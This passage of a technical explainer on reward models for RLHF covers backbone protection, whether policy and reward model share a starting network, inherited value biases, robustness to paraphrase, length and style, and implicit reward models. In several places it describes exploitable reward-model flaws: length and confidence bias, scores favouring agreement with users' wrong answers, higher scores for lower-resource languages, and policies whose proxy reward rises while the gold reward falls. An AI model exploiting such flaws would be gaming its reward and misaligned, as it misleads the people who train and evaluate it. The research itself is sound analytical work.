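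The table below shows the results with Gemma 2B. Each cell gives pairwise accuracy on familiar data, then accuracy on HHH-Alignment.

| Training comparisons | Frozen backbone | Ordinary training | Output layer kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 62.2 / 68.8 | 66.1 / 65.1 | 69.0 / 71.9 |
| 40,000 | 63.9 / 68.6 | 68.8 / 70.3 | 71.5 / 78.7 |
| 400,000 | 63.8 / 66.4 | 72.1 / 73.4 | 73.2 / 79.8 |

With 400,000 comparisons, keeping the output layer added 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment but only 1.1 on familiar data. If the method protects inherited knowledge, it should help more on unfamiliar data. But preventing distortion by a random head is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the gain on HHH-Alignment was about as large with 400,000 comparisons as with 8,000, while the damage seen in the frozen-backbone test had disappeared by 40,000. The text loss may also keep the network from overfitting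 to accidental features of the comparisons.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the preferred responses in the text loss with ordinary pretraining text from websites, papers and books. With 400,000 comparisons, the model scored 79.2% on HHH-Alignment, almost as high as with the full method. With 40,000, it scored 74.5%, about halfway between ordinary training and the full method. Preserving the ability to predict general text gave part of the benefit, and training on the preferred responses gave the rest.

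The new reward model also had an advantage over the ordinary one when each was used to train a Gemma 2B policy with PPO. Both reward models had learned from 20,000 comparisons. GPT-4o, judging responses to 100 prompts, preferred the policy trained with the new reward model 68% of the time and the policy trained with the ordinary one 27% of the time. The PPO training had no KL penalty, so the ordinary reward model's weaknesses could affect the policy more than they would have in the standard recipe.

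The method's advantage was less clear over a simple alternative, averaging the scores of three separately trained reward models. With 400,000 comparisons, averaging scored 76.8% on HHH-Alignment, below the new method, but 73.7% on MT-Bench, slightly above the new method's 73.4%. Averaging also takes three times as much training. Yang and colleagues tested no models larger than 10 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much the method would improve a much larger reward model.

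### Whether the policy and reward model should share a starting point

The strongest evidence that a shared starting point matters comes from *RewardBench 2*. The paper used each of 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO, starting each time from Tulu 3 8B after SFT. It measured each policy's average score on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and following instructions. Before PPO, the policy scored 54.1.

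They also used each reward model to pick the best of 16 responses from the same SFT network. The best-of-16 scores are averaged over a different set of tasks, so they can be compared with one another but not with the PPO scores.

| Reward model | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine good models built on Tulu | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built on Tulu, trained on comparisons for other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
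| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three deliberately poor models built on Tulu | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at best-of-16, but they were among the worst when used for PPO training. The one with the highest benchmark score improved the policy by only 0.4 points, while a Tulu-based model that scored 23 points lower on the benchmark improved it by about six.

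Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 come from the same pretrained network, so the difference came from post-training. The reward model also didn't have to start from exactly the same checkpoint as the policy, since reward models built on the final version of Tulu did about as well as those built on the SFT version.

In the best-of-16 tests, the Llama-based reward models picked good responses from the SFT network more reliably than any of the other reward models, so they could judge Tulu's responses. The problem must come from something PPO does that best-of-16 does not.

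PPO can move the policy much further from the SFT network than best-of-16, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 1.8, and a mismatched reward model may be less reliable on the responses PPO reaches. PPO also depends on the size of the scores, whereas best-of-n uses only their order. If a reward model ranks the policy's responses correctly but gives them all similar scores, the KL penalty can outweigh the differences. The researchers repeated the Llama-based runs with the penalty coefficient β reduced from 0.05 to 0.0325, and the gap remained. This suggests that score size alone doesn't explain the gap, though the reduction was modest.

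Reward models may also favour text that resembles the output of the network they started from. *RewardBench 2* scored responses from eight language models to 977 prompts and found a slight tendency of this kind, whichever preference data the reward models had learned from. A Llama-based reward model could therefore push a Tulu policy towards Llama's style at the expense of better answers. Language models that judge responses in writing do not show this tendency consistently. Among 20 such judges, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that eight favoured their own responses, nine were biased against them and three were close to neutral.

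Every run in the experiment started from the same policy. Without runs that start from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it's impossible to know whether the mismatch caused the poor results or whether these three reward models would have produced poor results with any policy. All 17 reward models also used the same tokens as the policy, which ruled out reward models from other families.

Other results suggest that a mismatch isn't always harmful. InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model successfully trained a 175-billion-parameter policy, so the two cannot have started from the same network. Yang and colleagues trained their Gemma policy with reward models built on Mistral 7B, which comes from a different company, and the policy's gold reward continued to rise when the reward model kept its output layer. But the gold reward came from another reward model built on Mistral 7B, so it may have shared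 the first one's preferences.

*RewardBench 2* advises copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own network, instead of downloading the finished model. Although the cause is uncertain, this advice is sensible because the Tulu-based reward models produced similar policies across a wide range of benchmark scores.

### Inherited values

A reward model also inherits preferences that nobody chose when collecting the comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma 2 and others on Meta's Llama 3. They had the models score a large set of possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

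Psychologists have compiled lists of words about agency, meaning individual goals (success, freedom, ability), and communion, meaning relationships (love, family, friendship). The Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, as expected if the scores reflect values and don't just favor certain words. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations, and even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers.

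The same pattern appears in the probabilities the original language models give these words, both before and after post-training. To check that it did not come from differences in the preference data, Christian and colleagues trained new reward models from a Llama and a Gemma network, using identical comparisons and settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed early in training and levelled off about a third of the way through. It took about 100,000 comparisons to reduce the gap substantially. Even that many did not close the gap between reward models built on Qwen and those built on the other two families.

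A plausible reason is that few comparisons bear on such questions. If labellers mostly choose between two explanations or two pieces of code, training does little to change whether "love" scores above "freedom", and the starting network's preference remains. Other biases come from the comparisons themselves. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines reward models that favour superficial features such as length because those features are more common among preferred responses in the training data. It proposes adding comparisons in which the response with the unwanted feature loses. This addresses the fault in the data directly, whereas an inherited bias can remain even if the comparisons are sound.

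Protecting the backbone may preserve the starting network's biases along with its useful knowledge. Christian and colleagues examined Llama- and Gemma-based reward models that Yang and colleagues had trained with the output layer kept. These still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their training data also differed from that of the other reward models, and Christian and colleagues say that more targeted experiments are needed to tell whether the method makes inherited biases last longer.

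The researchers measured the scores of short answers and did not train policies to see how far the biases would spread. If the biases do carry over to trained policies, starting the policy and the reward model from the same network has a disadvantage. If both lean towards freedom over love, the scores would not correct the policy's bias, and the KL penalty would also hold the policy close to where it began.

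## What counts as an unseen response, and how well reward models score each kind

An unseen response is one that does not appear in the reward model's training comparisons. Almost every response in reinforcement learning is unseen, but some are much further from the training data than others. The table lists five kinds of unseen response. Its examples are invented summaries of the beach post. The reward model in these examples was trained on comparisons between the SFT network's summaries, such as A and B.

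| Kind of unseen response | Example |
|---|---|
| New sample from the same source | Another summary from the SFT network, which leaves out that this is a first date |
| Same content in another form | Summary B in different words, a different layout or Dutch |
| New writer or new subject | A fluent summary by another company's model, which wrongly has the couple driving to the beach |
| Better than anything in the training data | A summary with the first date, the cycling and the nerves, which adds that it will be no day for swimming |
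| Selected for its score | The highest-scoring summary out of 10,000 |

A reward model that scores one kind of unseen response accurately may not do so for the next. Suppose the reward model gives extra points for the phrase "first ever date". The SFT network usually copies that phrase from the post when it mentions the date, so the reward model ranks new samples from that network correctly, but it scores a summary too low if it states the same fact in other words. A reward model that handles rewording may still score fluent summaries as if they were accurate. That works for the SFT network's summaries but fails for the fluent one with the wrong journey. A model that penalizes the wrong journey may give no credit for the remark about swimming, because no training comparison depended on such a detail. A model that does give credit for it may slightly overvalue requests for tips. This hardly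 matters for ordinary summaries, but the top scorer out of 10,000 may be one that asks for tips five times.

Selection favours responses whose scores are too high, so its effects show up mainly in training runs. The other four kinds can be tested with a fixed set of comparisons.

### New samples, small edits and new labellers

The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with a labeller on 69.7% of pairs of summaries from their SFT network. Two labellers agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, so the reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would. Both summaries in each pair came from the same model with the same settings, so the reward model could not succeed just by recognising which model produced better summaries. Doubling the number of training comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the size of the reward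 model raised it by about 1.8%.

The team also tested whether the reward model scores summaries higher after small improvements. Labellers improved summaries with minimal edits, and other people compared the versions without knowing which was edited. These people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, and the reward model gave it the higher score 82.8% of the time. In one case, changing "a guy" to "my ex" raised the score by 0.69. In another, a summary wrongly said the writer had lost a good friend instead of a good phone, and correcting the error lowered the score by 0.64.

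The reward model agreed with people much less when the edit made the summary shorter. People preferred the shorter version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. When the edit made the summary longer, the reward model preferred the edited version 89.2% of the time and people 88.6%, according to an appendix whose totals differ slightly. The reward model is therefore biased towards length, even though the overall figures nearly match, because the bias shows only when the better summary is the shorter one.

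Some artificial summaries exposed other gaps. The reward model scored a summary above a version that swapped the people's roles 97.2% of the time, so it was not just matching words. But it scored a post's title above the same title printed twice only 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the smaller reward model, which has 1.3 billion parameters. On a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, the smaller model usually gave a higher score to summaries with "What should I do?" added at the end.

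A reward model may also have to predict the choices of people who labelled none of its training data. To test this, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and held out each group in turn, training on the comparisons from the other four. Accuracy was 69.6% for the labellers left out and 72.4% for those whose comparisons were in the training data. The drop is small, but all five groups came from one team, whose members had passed the same screening test. A separate team, hired without screening, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labellers. But that comparison tests the finished policy rather than the reward model, and people agree more easily that InstructGPT is better than GPT-3 than on which of two similar responses is better.

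### The same content in another form

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters the comparisons of the original RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. In one comparison, the prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean, and "Dolphin and shark" is a better response than a sentence listing three animals. The alterations include paraphrasing the prompt and both responses, adding typos and putting spaces around the punctuation.

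All ten leading reward models that Wu and colleagues tested lost accuracy on altered comparisons, including three generative ones. The clearest case is in RewardBench's mathematics comparisons, where every correct solution has its final answer in a box and every incorrect one has it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, so part of its original score must have come from recognising the box. The scalar-head model with the highest accuracy on the original comparisons lost its lead under 18 of the 28 alterations.

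They then tried to make a reward model more consistent. Their models learned from ratings, and for each response y with rating s they added a paraphrase ỹ and minimised

L = [r(x, y) − s]² + α · [r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ)]²

The second term penalises any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. With α = 10, the results were as follows, in percentages except for the paraphrase column, which is in percentage points.

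| RewardBench category | Ordinary training, before / after alteration | Drop from paraphrasing alone | Consistency training, before / after alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 / 78.3 | 5.0 | 90.5 / 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 / 54.1 | 6.6 | 66.4 / 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 / 75.3 | 11.8 | 78.9 / 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 / 65.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 / 69.1 |

Outside safety, paraphrasing lowered accuracy much less than the average alteration did. Training on paraphrases also made the reward model lose less accuracy from typing errors, odd formatting and other alterations, so the benefit extended beyond the kind of change it was trained on. However, the training lowered accuracy on the original comparisons. On safety, the paraphrase-trained model was less accurate than the ordinary one even on altered comparisons, perhaps because its training data had no safety examples. When the two reward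 models were used to choose responses or to train a language model, a language model acting as judge preferred the responses obtained with the paraphrase-trained one in up to 59% of cases.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) similarly found that reward models' preferences persisted after a language model reworded every response in the benchmark. The better responses in this benchmark satisfy a particular user's requirements and the worse ones do not, and rewording does not change that difference in content.

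#### Length and layout

Good answers vary in length and formatting, and *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this affects scores. In one example, about Schrödinger's cat, a correct one-sentence answer that mentions quantum superposition scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer wrong, but it still scored 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66.

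For each prompt, RM-Bench contains a correct and an incorrect response, each written in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting). Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the Easy comparisons, the styles match in the Normal ones, and the incorrect response has the more elaborate style in the Hard ones. The best reward model overall in 2024 scored 46.6% on the Hard comparisons, below the 50% expected from guessing, and about 30% on the Hard comparisons about mathematics and code.

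*Skywork-Reward-V2* improved on these results by training on a large curated dataset, and an experimental version also added rejected comparisons with their labels reversed. But the weakness persists with ordinary data. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on an earlier public preference dataset, and it did no better than the models of 2024.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
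|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2024, Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Earlier public data, Gemma 2 9B (2026) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Curated data, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Curated data, Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Curated data, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Curated data plus reversed labels, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The models in the first and fifth rows start from networks of the same family and size, so most of the gain between them probably comes from the data. The starting network still matters, since the Qwen3 and Llama models of equal size score 16 points apart on Hard.

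Correcting a bias in reward models can create the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, three of them from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, on school mathematics questions. Each question had a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length, and a padded version of the correct answer nearly three times as long. An unbiased model would score both correct versions above the wrong one equally often. All five models showed a significant length bias. The oldest favoured the padded answers, but several of the newest penalised them, sometimes enough to score a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

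When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a confident wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. A policy trained on these scores would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

The team could remove some of these biases without retraining. They averaged the hidden representations of padded answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that stands for verbosity. Before computing the score, they removed the part of the hidden representation that lies along it:

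h′ = h − (p · h) p

Removing the component of h along p has the same effect as replacing the head's vector u with u − (u · p) p, because the scalar head only takes an inner product with h. The score then no longer depends on that direction. This correction worked for length and hedging, and overall accuracy on *RewardBench 2* did not fall significantly. It did not work well for flattery, probably because no single direction captures it.

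Reward models should still consider style, since users sometimes ask for a particular one. *RMGAP* (2026) tests this by pairing each of four responses in different styles with a prompt that calls for that style. Every prompt also has two paraphrases. Five reward models of about eight billion parameters averaged between 63% and 70%. Two of them were Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which do well when style should not matter but were unreliable when the prompt called for a particular style.

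#### Other languages

Most preference data is in English. More than 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English. The finished policy could still follow instructions in French, but it sometimes answered in English. Researchers test reward models directly with M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench into more than 20 languages, and MM-Eval, whose main part covers 18. According to *CroCo* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model scores higher on M-RewardBench than the models in the benchmark's original paper.

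It is uncertain how much of any remaining gap is due to the reward models, because a poor translation can also make a good response harder to tell from a bad one, and sources disagree about how the translations were made. *mR3* (2025) describes them as machine translations that people then filtered, while *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) describes them as fully professional.

Accuracy within each language also misses any overall shift in that language's scores, because the shift cancels when both responses are in the same language. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* compares how evaluators, including four scalar-head reward models, score the same answers in 23 languages, and finds that answers in languages with less available text tend to get higher scores. A policy that can choose its language could therefore raise its score by switching to one of these languages.

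### New writers and new subjects

Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward model only on summaries of Reddit posts and then tested it on summaries of news articles. It agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). This is much weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because always choosing the longer summary would have agreed with labellers 62.4% of the time on the news articles, compared with 56.9% on the Reddit posts. A reward model biased towards length would therefore do fairly well on news even if little else had carried over. The model's four-point advantage over length alone is still real evidence of transfer.

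A change of writer can also affect scores when the subject stays the same. Fein and colleagues found that reward models raise or lower a response's score depending on how closely it resembles particular language models' writing. Removing a single direction did not fix this bias. The slight preference for the starting network's own style in *RewardBench 2* may be an example of it. The bias matters when comparisons come from one family of models and the policy belongs to another, because the policy's whole style is then new to the reward model.

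### Better responses

There is less evidence about how reward models score responses better than those in their training data, and the best early test is only partial. Stiennon and colleagues measured their reward model's agreement with labellers again, on pairs of summaries from their trained policy. Labellers preferred that policy's summaries to the SFT network's.

| Method of choosing the better summary | Agreement with labellers, SFT network's summaries | Agreement with labellers, trained policy's summaries |
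|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| Reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Word overlap with the poster's own summary (ROUGE) | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Probability under the SFT network | 54.3% | 47.3% |

On the policy's summaries, the reward model's accuracy fell by about seven points, but people also found these summaries harder to tell apart, and the model remained about as good as a second labeller. The estimate for labellers on these summaries is rough, with a standard error of 5.9 points. The two methods based on imitation did no better than guessing. Measuring how closely a summary resembles the demonstrations is of little use once both summaries are better than the demonstrations, but the reward model could still distinguish between them to some extent.

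The test shows that the reward model could rank good summaries against one another, but not that it would score an exceptional one above everything in its training data. Both summaries in each pair came from the same policy. The training data also included more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from earlier trained policies, so summaries of this quality were not entirely new relative to that data.

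### What pairwise accuracy leaves out

Nearly all of these results are pairwise accuracies, which depend heavily on the choice of pairs. Liu and colleagues compared the benchmark scores of four reward models with the performance of policies trained with those models, and found a correlation of 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for the original RewardBench. Neither correlation is statistically significant with so few models, but one would expect RewardBench's to be lower if its pairs were too easy.

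Accuracy also ignores the size of the score differences. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed that this can make a perfectly accurate reward model nearly useless for reinforcement learning. Their argument concerns reward variance, which measures how widely the scores of the policy's own responses to a prompt are spread:

Var(r) = ½ · average of [r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]²

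Here y and y′ are two responses drawn independently from the policy. Responses that the policy almost never writes contribute almost nothing.

The link to training comes from the gradient of the policy's expected score, which, leaving aside the KL penalty, is

average of [r(x, y) − r̄(x)] · ∇ log π(y | x)

where r̄(x) is the policy's average score for the prompt. Each response becomes more or less likely according to how far its score is from the average. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, every bracket is close to zero and the policy hardly changes. The gradient might still have grown quickly once training got under way. Razin and colleagues proved that it can't, because its rates of change are also small when the variance is low. The time needed to improve the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to Var(r)^(−1/3), and this applies to the gold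 reward as well as to the reward model's own score.

Suppose a policy writes summaries A and B equally often, and B is better. One reward model scores them 0.50 and 0.51, and another scores them 0.2 and 0.8. Both models have perfect accuracy on this pair, but the variances of their scores are 0.000025 and 0.09, a ratio of 3,600. The minimum training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so it is about 15 times as long with the first model.

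Multiplying the first model's scores by 60 would raise the variance, but it would also multiply every other score difference, including any errors, and have the same effect as dividing the KL penalty's coefficient β by 60. Razin and colleagues therefore put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. The important difference between the models is how much of that scale they use to separate the responses the policy is likely to write. A model that uses most of it to separate gibberish from competent summaries has little left to separate A from B.

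By the same reasoning, they proved that a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response can learn faster from an almost completely inaccurate reward model than from a perfectly accurate one. The inaccurate model only has to score one good response much higher than all the others. The policy then quickly learns to produce that response, and how the model ranks the others makes no difference.

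The test of the theory on real language models used a fine-tuned version of Pythia, an openly available model with 2.8 billion parameters, and a strong existing reward model as the gold reward. Five trained reward models differed in their share of on-policy comparisons, which are pairs sampled from the policy before reinforcement learning. The remaining comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses by other models. A sixth reward model was the gold reward with its score differences compressed but its rankings unchanged.

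| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy comparisons | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Policies trained on the compressed gold reward improved much more slowly than those trained on less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. Accuracy matters most in longer training, where the gold reward of policies trained on a learned reward model levelled off sooner and could start to fall.

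After one epoch, the improvement in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. The negative correlations depend on including two perfectly accurate models with low variance, one of them deliberately built that way, so they do not mean that accuracy does harm. Among the five learned models, variance and on-policy accuracy rise together, so it is impossible to tell from those five alone which was responsible for the improvement. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

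The table also shows that off-policy accuracy can be misleading. The model trained without on-policy comparisons had the lowest on-policy accuracy of the five but the highest off-policy accuracy, so a benchmark made of other models' responses would have ranked it first. In the experiments, reward models with this profile worked poorly for training policies and tended to produce policies whose reward-model scores rose while the gold reward fell.

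High variance isn't enough either. Razin and colleagues also trained several policies with four publicly available reward models. The least accurate of the four had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but not the largest rise in the gold reward. The best reward model differed between policies, as the theory predicts, because a reward model can score one policy's likely responses far apart and another's close together. This may partly explain why the Llama-based reward models in *RewardBench 2* did so well at best-of-16 and so badly in PPO. For best-of-n, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, however small its score differences.

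## How a judgement learned on one response carries over to another

When a reward model is trained on a set of comparisons, each step also changes the scores of texts outside that set. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the direction and size of those changes. The formula explains why a judgement about one response can apply to a paraphrase of it, and why an irrelevant preference, such as one for longer responses, spreads in the same way.

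### One training step

Suppose the backbone stays fixed, so that training changes only the head's weight vector u. A comparison has a preferred response with hidden representation h_w and a rejected one with h_l. One step with learning rate η moves the head against the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss:

u′ = u + η g (h_w − h_l), where g = 1 − σ(r_w − r_l)

Now take any other response, to the same prompt or a different one, with hidden representation h_new. Its score changes by

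Δr = u′ · h_new − u · h_new = η g · h_new · (h_w − h_l)

The factor g, the weight from the gradient of the loss, is always positive. The new response's score therefore rises if its representation has a larger inner product with the preferred response's representation than with the rejected one's, and falls if it has a smaller one. The words of the new response affect this change only through its representation.

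Adding up the steps of a whole training run gives

r_new = u₀ · h_new + η Σ g_i · h_new · (h_w,i − h_l,i)

where u₀ is the random starting head and the sum runs over the training comparisons. The score of an unseen response is therefore a weighted sum of its similarities to responses that labellers judged. A mislabelled comparison enters the sum with the wrong sign.

Anything the two responses in a comparison have in common cancels out in h_w − h_l. Both summaries of the beach post are about a beach, so comparing them doesn't train the head to score text about beaches higher or lower.

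In practice, training changes the backbone too. For small steps the formula keeps its form, with gradients in place of hidden representations:

Δr ≈ η g · ∇r_new · (∇r_w − ∇r_l)

The gradients are taken with respect to all the network's parameters. The head contributes the formula above to this expression. The backbone's contribution depends on the architecture and is hard to interpret, but it is not negligible, since the small Gemma reward model gained about eight points of accuracy when its backbone was trained too.

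### A two-dimensional example

Real hidden representations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the calculation. Say the preferred response is at (1, 0.2) and the rejected one at (0.1, 0.9). The head starts at zero and the learning rate is 1. Both scores are then zero, so g = 0.5, and after one step

u = 0.5 × (1 − 0.1, 0.2 − 0.9) = (0.45, −0.35)

The reward model now also scores two responses that were not in the comparison. The backbone places a paraphrase of the good response at (0.9, 0.3) and a paraphrase of the bad one at (0.2, 0.8).

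| Response | Representation | Score after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred, in training | (1, 0.2) | 0.38 |
| Rejected, in training | (0.1, 0.9) | −0.27 |
| Paraphrase of the preferred response | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.30 |
| Paraphrase of the rejected response | (0.2, 0.8) | −0.19 |

The difference in score between the paraphrases is 0.49, compared with 0.65 for the original pair, so about three quarters of the judgement has carried over. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the model now predicts that 62% of people would prefer the good paraphrase to the bad one. Before the step it predicted 50%, and neither paraphrase was in its training data.

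This works because the backbone had already placed each paraphrase near its original. Had it placed the good paraphrase at (0.2, 0.8) and the bad one at (0.9, 0.3), the same step would have ranked them in the wrong order with equal confidence. A response at (0.7, 0.9) is at right angles to the difference between the two training responses, so the step doesn't change its score.

### Irrelevant features carry over too

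A third coordinate can represent length. The preferred response happens to be long, at (1, 0.2, 1), and the rejected one short, at (0.1, 0.9, 0.2). The same step gives u = (0.45, −0.35, 0.4). The labeller may have ignored length, but the head has learned to reward it because the two responses differed in length.

A short paraphrase of the good response, at (0.9, 0.3, 0.2), now scores 0.38. A paraphrase of the bad response that is as long as the preferred response, at (0.2, 0.8, 1), scores 0.21. Padding the second paraphrase until its third coordinate reaches 1.5 raises its score to 0.41, which is higher than the first paraphrase's score.

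A second comparison could undo this if the quality coordinates were the same but the preferred response was the shorter one. The two length differences would then cancel, and u, averaged over the two comparisons, would return to (0.45, −0.35, 0). A feature therefore still affects the score after training only if preferred responses have more or less of it on average than rejected ones.

In real data, the effects of length on the head don't fully cancel, because people choose the longer response more often than the shorter one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always choosing the longer response would match about 57% of people's choices in two large public collections, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. If length differences were all of similar size, 57 of every 100 comparisons would push the head towards length and 43 would push it back, a surplus of 14. This tendency is weak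 but consistent over thousands of comparisons.

Some of that surplus may be deserved, because extra length sometimes makes an answer better. *Reward Bias Substitution* also describes earlier work on two remedies, balancing the lengths in the training data and giving length a separate head. Both weakened the link between length and score, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

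The third coordinate is a simplification, but real reward models have something like it. Fein and colleagues found a verbosity direction in hidden representations using only answers to school mathematics questions. Removing it from the oldest of their five models cut the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07 on the varied prompts of *RewardBench 2*. The direction thus accounted for most of that model's length bias in other kinds of text, as one would expect if the model represents length in much the same way everywhere.

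Agreement with the user is harder to separate from correctness. When the team added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each reward model could answer correctly, the models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement reduced this but had drawbacks, such as less agreement with users who were right. In the example's terms, agreement and correctness share a coordinate, so no change to u can remove one and keep the other.

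The sum over training comparisons also suggests a way to trace a bias to the comparisons that contribute most to it. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) does this for reward models, using influence functions to estimate how much a single training example affects the model's loss on a chosen set of test comparisons. If every test comparison ranks a concise response above a long one, the training examples that raise the loss most are likely to be those that caused the length bias.

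### Implicit reward models

A scalar head isn't the only way to get a score from a language model. An implicit reward model has no head, and its score comes from the probabilities that the language model gives to the tokens of the response:

r_IM(x, y) = β · log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model it started from, and β is a fixed positive number. A response scores above zero if training has made it more likely. With β = 0.01, the value Razin and colleagues used, a response that has become ten times as likely scores 0.023.

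The formula comes from the reinforcement learning objective with its KL penalty. For a given reward r, the policy that maximises the objective is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r gives the implicit reward plus β log Z(x). That extra term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in every comparison. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this expression for r into the Bradley–Terry loss, so any model trained this way can also serve as a reward model.

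Scalar-head and implicit reward models generalise differently, even when they start from the same network and learn from the same comparisons with the same loss. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds from three chat models with two or seven billion parameters. On held-out comparisons from the training dataset, the scalar head was more accurate in 52% of the experiments, practically a tie. On comparisons from other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. The implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower in the worst case.

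The difference also affected policies trained with these reward models. Lin and colleagues trained a Gemma 2B policy in two rounds, using either a scalar-head or an implicit reward model to label its new responses. The policy's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 5.9% to 13.9% with the scalar head and reached 11.1% with the implicit model.

### Why the exact tokens matter

Razin and colleagues traced the difference to the output layer. An implicit reward model keeps that layer, and its score is a sum over the tokens of the response. With U_v for the output layer's row for token v, and h_k for the representation of the prompt and the tokens before position k, the log probability of a response is

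log π(y | x) = Σ_k [ U_(y_k) · h_k − log Σ_v e^(U_v · h_k) ]

A training step on a preferred response raises the probability of each of its tokens at its position. Probabilities add up to 1, so the probability of other tokens there, often including synonyms, must fall. For example, if a model learns to answer "yes", it becomes less likely to answer "certainly" in the same place.

The formula for an unseen response's change in score makes this precise. With the backbone fixed, it compares every position k of the new response with every position l of the preferred one, and adds up terms of the form

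ρ · (h_k · h_l)

It then subtracts the same sum for the rejected response and multiplies the result by η g β². The inner product measures how similar the two contexts are, as before. The new element is the coefficient ρ, which depends on the tokens themselves:

ρ = [1 if the tokens are the same, otherwise 0] − p(new token in the old context) − p(old token in the new context) + overlap

The overlap is the inner product of the two next-token distributions. Suppose that in both contexts the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.3 and "no" 0.2. The overlap is then 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If both the preferred response and the new response have "yes" at this position, ρ = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.38 = 0.38, and the new response's score rises. If the new response has "certainly" instead, ρ = 0 − 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.38 = −0.42, and its score falls.

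In a reward model with a scalar head, similarity to the preferred response always raises a response's score. In an implicit reward model, similarity can lower the score when the two responses use different words, and the score falls most when those words appear in the most similar contexts. For the same reason, a paraphrase of a rejected response can score higher after training.

### The theorem on unseen tokens

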